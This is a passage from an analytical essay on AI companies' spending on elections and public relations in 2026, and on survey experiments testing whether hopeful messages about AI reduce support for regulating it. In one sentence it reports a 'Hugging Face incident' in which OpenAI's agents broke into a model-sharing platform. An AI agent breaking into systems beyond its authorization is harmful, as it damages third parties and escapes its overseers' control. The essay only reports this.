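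The spending had disappointing results. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about 45 times the total of FLI's three Existential Hope grants to Foresight. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Chow (2026) also concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

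A group's win rate is a poor guide to how much its spending mattered, whether the rate is high or low. Leading the Future claimed successes in several primaries, but a group can get a good record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI groups imitated. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

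The losses are also hard to interpret. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Supporting strict AI rules gave those candidates little protection. Leading the Future could count Bores's loss as a win, but the man who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety.

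### Academies, fellowships and a long essay

Companies have also paid for programmes that people might use. J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, lists three in a newspaper commentary, *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (2026). Meta is starting an academy to train tradespeople to build its data centres. Anthropic's Claude Corps places young people in nonprofits to help them adopt AI, and Branch suspects the name is meant to remind people of the Peace Corps. OpenAI and Microsoft are training teachers to use AI.

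Branch argues that the companies are treating a problem with accountability as a problem with publicity. They told workers that AI would take their jobs, and told artists that it would use their own work to outperform them. People believed them and drew the natural conclusion. He grants that the programs may help some workers, nonprofits and teachers, but he doesn't think they can repair the trust the companies have lost.

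Branch shows persuasively that the reassurance came after the backlash. He is less persuasive about motive, because he treats three different programs as one campaign. Meta needs electricians and would probably have to train some even if it were popular. Training teachers to use ChatGPT is ordinary marketing, since it makes them future customers. Claude Corps fits his charge best, though a nonprofit that gets a capable assistant for a year may not care about the company's motive. Branch also leaves the companies no way to improve their reputation that he would accept as sincere, except submitting to regulation, though he may be content with that.

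In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words promising that AI would free up people's time and that "the abundance of the future can be shared by everyone" (Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*). He also found it surprising that many people who develop AI talk about it with so much doom. Nearly any wealth can be shared, so a reader would want to know who decides whether this wealth will be.

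Geoff Mulgan puts promises like these into a larger pattern. In Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, he starts from a contradiction. To raise money, AI executives have to say that their technology will transform the world. But if it will, a private company is hardly the right body to guide it. He thinks they escape the contradiction with seven moves:

1. Distract: fund ethics centres and safety tests in place of laws.
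2. Amplify: talk about human extinction, which draws attention away from present harms.
3. Mystify: promise magic, as when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of solving everything.
4. Feint: praise regulation in public and lobby against it in private.
5. Co-opt: place friendly people in government.
6. Threaten: warn countries that they will lose investment.
7. Block: oppose any institution strong enough to stand up to the companies.

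Hopeful visions belong under the third. Mulgan quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted people to work on eliminating concrete evils rather than achieving abstract goods. The "super-abundance" that Elon Musk promises is abstract, but the line is harder to draw than Mulgan suggests, because many of these visions are about curing diseases, which are concrete evils. Popper's advice would count most against visions of general bliss and least against a scenario about a particular vaccine and how people pay for it.

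The fourth move is the one outsiders can check. Mulgan puts the industry's federal lobbying at more than $40 million in the first half of 2026, with about 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington. If a company publishes a hopeful essay calling for sensible laws, someone can look up what its lobbyists asked for that month. Brockman's donations are a partial example. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that the world should solve alignment first, while Brockman, its president, helps pay for a campaign against state AI laws. However, Brockman is free to disagree with Altman, and he wants a national rulebook of some sort.

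The list as a whole is too broad. Mulgan's example of the second move is a 2015 gathering in Puerto Rico where Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of FLI met Hassabis, Musk and others. He says that nothing came of it. But FLI went on to demand a pause, legislation and a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't fit the charge of distracting governments from acting. He also says philanthropy has been "largely silent or complicit", which may be fair to many foundations but isn't fair to FLI.

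### How different are the nonprofits?

Legal form doesn't separate the industry's campaigns from existential-hope work, since XPRIZE and Build American AI are nonprofits too. It is more useful to ask whether the funders will make money if AI development goes faster. Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Google clearly will, and FLI will not. Foresight can't give a full answer while its large donors remain anonymous, and companies can sponsor its conferences.

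The industry's campaigns also seek action, usually soon. Build American AI wants approval for data centres, and Leading the Future wants votes for particular candidates. Most existential-hope visions include no request, and when FLI and Anthony Aguirre add one, it is a request to stop. The film prize is closer to the nonprofits in this respect, since its only request to viewers is for a little money towards the film, through Republic Film.

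The nonprofits compare less favourably on conditions. The data-centre campaign names a condition that residents can check, though it concerns electricity, not AI safety. FLI's 2022 contest at least included a question about controlling AGI. Neither the Future Vision XPRIZE brief nor the criteria for Foresight's 2026 contest has an equivalent. An entry depicting a world in which AI behaves perfectly for no stated reason could win either contest, and a very similar one won the XPRIZE.

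Contrary to what one might expect, contests backed by AI companies sometimes required less AI content than other contests did. FLI required every entrant to include AGI, while the contest with Google's support would have accepted a film without any AI. The brief for Foresight's contest asked for a future in which "AI has gone right", and the XPRIZE brief asked for a hopeful, technology-enabled one. Without the names, a reader could easily guess wrong about which of these two contests had an AI company as its partner.

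## What hopeful messages do to public support for AI and its regulation

Hopeful messages about AI don't always have the effect their sponsors intend. A company's film can leave its audience unmoved, and a nonprofit's story can considerably increase support for AI without the nonprofit meaning it to. Several research groups have tested such messages by giving some people good news about AI and others bad news, then asking what governments should do. The good news has changed some answers, but so far it has raised support for subsidies more than it has reduced support for regulation.

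### Headlines about extinction, bias and benefits

Critics of the AI industry often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They could say the same about talk of AI curing diseases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint about extinction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and another 4,800 Americans for the third. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

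They randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's catastrophic risks, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three groups would read the same style of writing. People then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, immediate harms and benefits, how likely each was, and how much each would matter.

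The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third experiment found no such drop. People consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

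The effect of the benefits headlines is less clear. Hoes and Gilardi chart the ratings of the group shown those headlines, but their article gives estimates only for the catastrophe headlines. They also asked some people about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policy, but the article gives no results for either. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the missing estimates fairly easily.

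Their findings about fear may not apply to hope. People can worry about two harms at once, such as extinction and bias, but a benefit can make a harm seem worth accepting, which is what critics of hopeful visions fear.

### A speech by an imaginary politician

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested hopeful messages more directly in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, again with a preregistered plan. Most of them read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. The optimistic politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version said the future was uncertain and promised to do both.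 People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they paid it more attention than most real speeches get.

In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows the effect of each statement on people's answers, in percentage points relative to the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
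|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The optimistic statement worked as promotion, but only weakly. If everybody in the three countries had read it, about 61% would still have wanted politicians to intervene. It worked only on people who had been pessimistic about AI beforehand, so its effect did not come from people who already agreed with it.

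People could choose to sign an optimistic, a balanced or a pessimistic petition. Those who had read the optimistic statement were less willing to sign the pessimistic petition but no more willing to sign the optimistic one. The statement seems to have reduced opposition without increasing support, which might be enough for a company that mainly wants to be left alone.

The answers about particular policies are harder to interpret. The optimistic statement raised support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.3 points, and the balanced one raised it by 3.6. All three statements also slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, though this result is borderline significant. People who read the optimistic statement were less likely to say that politicians should intervene but, if anything, more likely to pick tougher rules from a list. Whether hope appears to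 weaken support for regulation may therefore depend on which question a survey asks.

### AI that saves energy

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. One group read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, another read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read neither. Participants gave most answers on a scale from −100 to 100.

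The good news raised people's belief that AI helps the environment by 21 points and their support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. It had a much smaller effect on support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, lowering it by 4 points from a control-group average of 42. Brodeur and colleagues report this drop as a finding in their abstract, but it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even in a one-sided test. The bad news raised support for the rules by 5 points, which is significant at that level.

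The subsidy result is large partly because the text and the subsidy were both about efficient buildings. But people who read the good news also became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although the text never mentioned chatbots. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that people treat very different technologies as one thing called "AI". If they are right, a story about a medical tool could help sell a general-purpose assistant, even if its author is careful to praise only the tool.

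The hopeful text also said AI could cut energy use by 40% and carbon emissions by up to 90% if people combined it with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. This condition may be one reason support for regulation fell so little, but the experiment didn't test a version without it.

### Hope inside a warning

Another experiment tested hope about avoiding a disaster. Johanna ran it for a master's dissertation at Oxford, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* The experiment gave 1,200 Americans either no article or one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

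All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but chance could explain the differences between the three. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible than readers of the frightening one found theirs, and they were more convinced that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article, and people who felt hopeful tended to support the pause less.

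This result is awkward for FLI, which funds hopeful visions and also wants a ban on superintelligence. Hope may help it win support for a regulator but make it harder to persuade people to back a ban. Johanna asks readers to be cautious about her findings because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also noted that she used only one article for each mood, so something other than the mood could have caused the differences.

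*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for groups that want stronger AI policy. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least. An experiment that compares a hopeful vision only with a story about extinction could therefore make hopeful messages look more effective than they are.

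None of these experiments reports how a hopeful message affects trust in AI companies. Battiston and colleagues asked people how much they trusted technology tycoons, but their main results don't include the answers.

### Two months later

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again in December 2024 and January 2025. They found no remaining differences between the groups in whether people wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

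The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups had been more than nine points, so this follow-up is good evidence that it had mostly closed. It is weak evidence about the effect of the optimistic statement alone. If the four groups kept their original proportions, the standard error for comparing the optimistic group with the control group would have been about 2.4 points, so an effect of 2.6 points could have lasted in full and gone undetected. Major political events also took place between the two surveys, including an American presidential election and the fall of the German government.

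A single statement is also a poor substitute for a film or for years of similar stories. Trippenbach and colleagues list five films that they say raised public concern about an issue, including *The Day After*, about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, about climate change. All five warn about a problem or expose one. Hopeful films may also be able to raise public concern, but none are on the list.

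### What the polls can show

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put it at 64% in late September, from a survey of 2,140 adults. In that survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view, and only 8% of all adults thought AI was developing too slowly. The polls asked different questions, so the higher figure in May may not reflect a real change in opinion.

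In the months between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, the industry and its investors paid for data-centre advertisements and election campaigns, and XPRIZE ran its competition for optimistic films. We can't tell from the polls whether these efforts failed, because we don't know what people would have thought without them.

A change in the polls alone can't show how much hopeful messages affected opinion, because other events affect it too. If layoffs and alarming news raised the share of people who think AI is moving too fast by six points, and hopeful messages lowered it by five, the polls would show a rise of one point. They would show the same rise if the news had added one point and the messages had done nothing. There was plenty of alarming news. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of AI companies were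 calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one because of competition with China. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

Events can also change how well a message works. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) told focus groups about the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in the previous round now seemed real to them. Focus groups are too small to measure how large such a change is, but a hopeful film released that month would have faced a different audience from the one its makers had planned for.

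Polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of a hopeful campaign. AP-NORC's poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so a change between two such polls has a margin of about 4.1 points. The optimistic statement moved opinion by 2.6 points among people who were all required to read it. If a real campaign reached a quarter of adults and moved them equally far, the national figure would change by less than one point.

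A simple comparison of places with more and less advertising also can't show the advertising's effect, because sponsors tend to spend where they expect trouble. Those places may have more trouble even if the advertising doesn't cause it.

Many people who are hopeful about AI also want it regulated. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate it, so at least 22% held both views. The pollster Echelon Insights found that college graduates had become much more optimistic about AI since 2023, while support for regulation among voters in general had not fallen. A vision that raises hopes therefore doesn't necessarily weaken support for regulation.

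### Investors, officials and engineers

A vision that fails to persuade the public could still persuade a few people with more influence over AI. Five investors who fund a data centre after reading an essay will do more for AI development than five thousand readers who feel slightly better about it. The experiments above can't detect this effect because they recruited ordinary adults. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers Hoes and Gilardi's work, makes a similar point about warnings, that findings about individuals don't show how stories about AI affect funding and regulators' attention.

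Most of the evidence on investors concerns promises made in requests for funding, from the 1955 Dartmouth proposal to today's start-up pitches. A fair test would give investors real money to divide between an AI fund and other funds after they read either a hopeful essay or a plain account of the same technology.

**Officials.** *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which 64% of local policymakers agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. Officials, like the public, thus already favoured regulation, but the surveys did not test whether a hopeful vision of AI would change their minds. Officials may also respond more to what they think voters want than to what they read. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians have had little reason to take strong positions on AI, since political messages about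 it made people less willing to sign petitions.

**Engineers.** *Most Americans think AI won't improve their lives, survey says* summarises a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 members of the public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Hopeful visions may have drawn some of the experts into the field, or optimists may have chosen it for other reasons. Since most of them are already hopeful, a new vision probably influences which projects they choose more than whether they approve of AI. An AI laboratory could test this by changing the essay linked in its job advertisements and counting who applies.

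Small audiences are also hard to study. An experiment with 400 legislative staff in two equal groups would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points but would usually miss a much smaller one. A hopeful essay that persuaded one staff member in twenty could matter a great deal in a close vote, but the experiment would probably miss an effect that small.

### Testing the condition

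No published experiment seems to have compared a conditional hopeful vision with an unconditional one. The closest comparison is between the optimistic and balanced politicians, whose readers ended up 6.6 points apart on whether politicians should intervene. This suggests that what accompanies the hope matters more than the hope itself. But the balanced politician both mentioned harms and promised to protect workers, so either could have caused the gap. The promise also isn't a condition, because the politician never says that things will go badly unless somebody keeps it.

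A decisive experiment would change only the condition. Everyone except a control group would read a story about a country in 2045 where AI has helped to cure several diseases. The versions would differ as follows:

- **With the condition:** a licensing agency blocks an unsafe system, and the cures come two years later from a safer one.
- **Without it:** the agency is missing, and more detail about the hospitals fills the space.
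- **With the failure shown:** the agency is there, and one page describes a neighbouring country that never paid for one.

The researchers would then ask each reader for two probabilities: the chance of a good future if governments license and test powerful AI, and the chance if they don't. The gap between the two distinguishes a conditional optimist from a booster. If the gap is no wider among people who read about the agency than among those who didn't, the condition made no difference to them and the story worked as boosterism, whatever its author intended. If the gap widens only among people who read the page about the neighbouring country, authors who want to be understood as conditional optimists have to describe failure as well as success.

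The questionnaire should also cover licensing, a long delay, subsidies and trust in AI companies, because the earlier experiments show that hope can push these answers in different directions.

The experiment would need about 5,400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the optimistic politician's. If the condition's effect is as large as the difference between the optimistic and balanced statements, about 800 per group would be enough. Researchers who wanted to question people again two months later would need to start with more, since many would drop out.

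At that second interview, researchers should ask people to retell the story in a few sentences, then show these summaries to new readers and ask them the same questions. Amodei's critics predicted that readers would remember his good future and forget what it depended on. Counting the summaries that mention the agency would test that prediction. If most leave it out, that would show that people can drop the condition from a hopeful vision when they retell it, even without lobbyists' influence.
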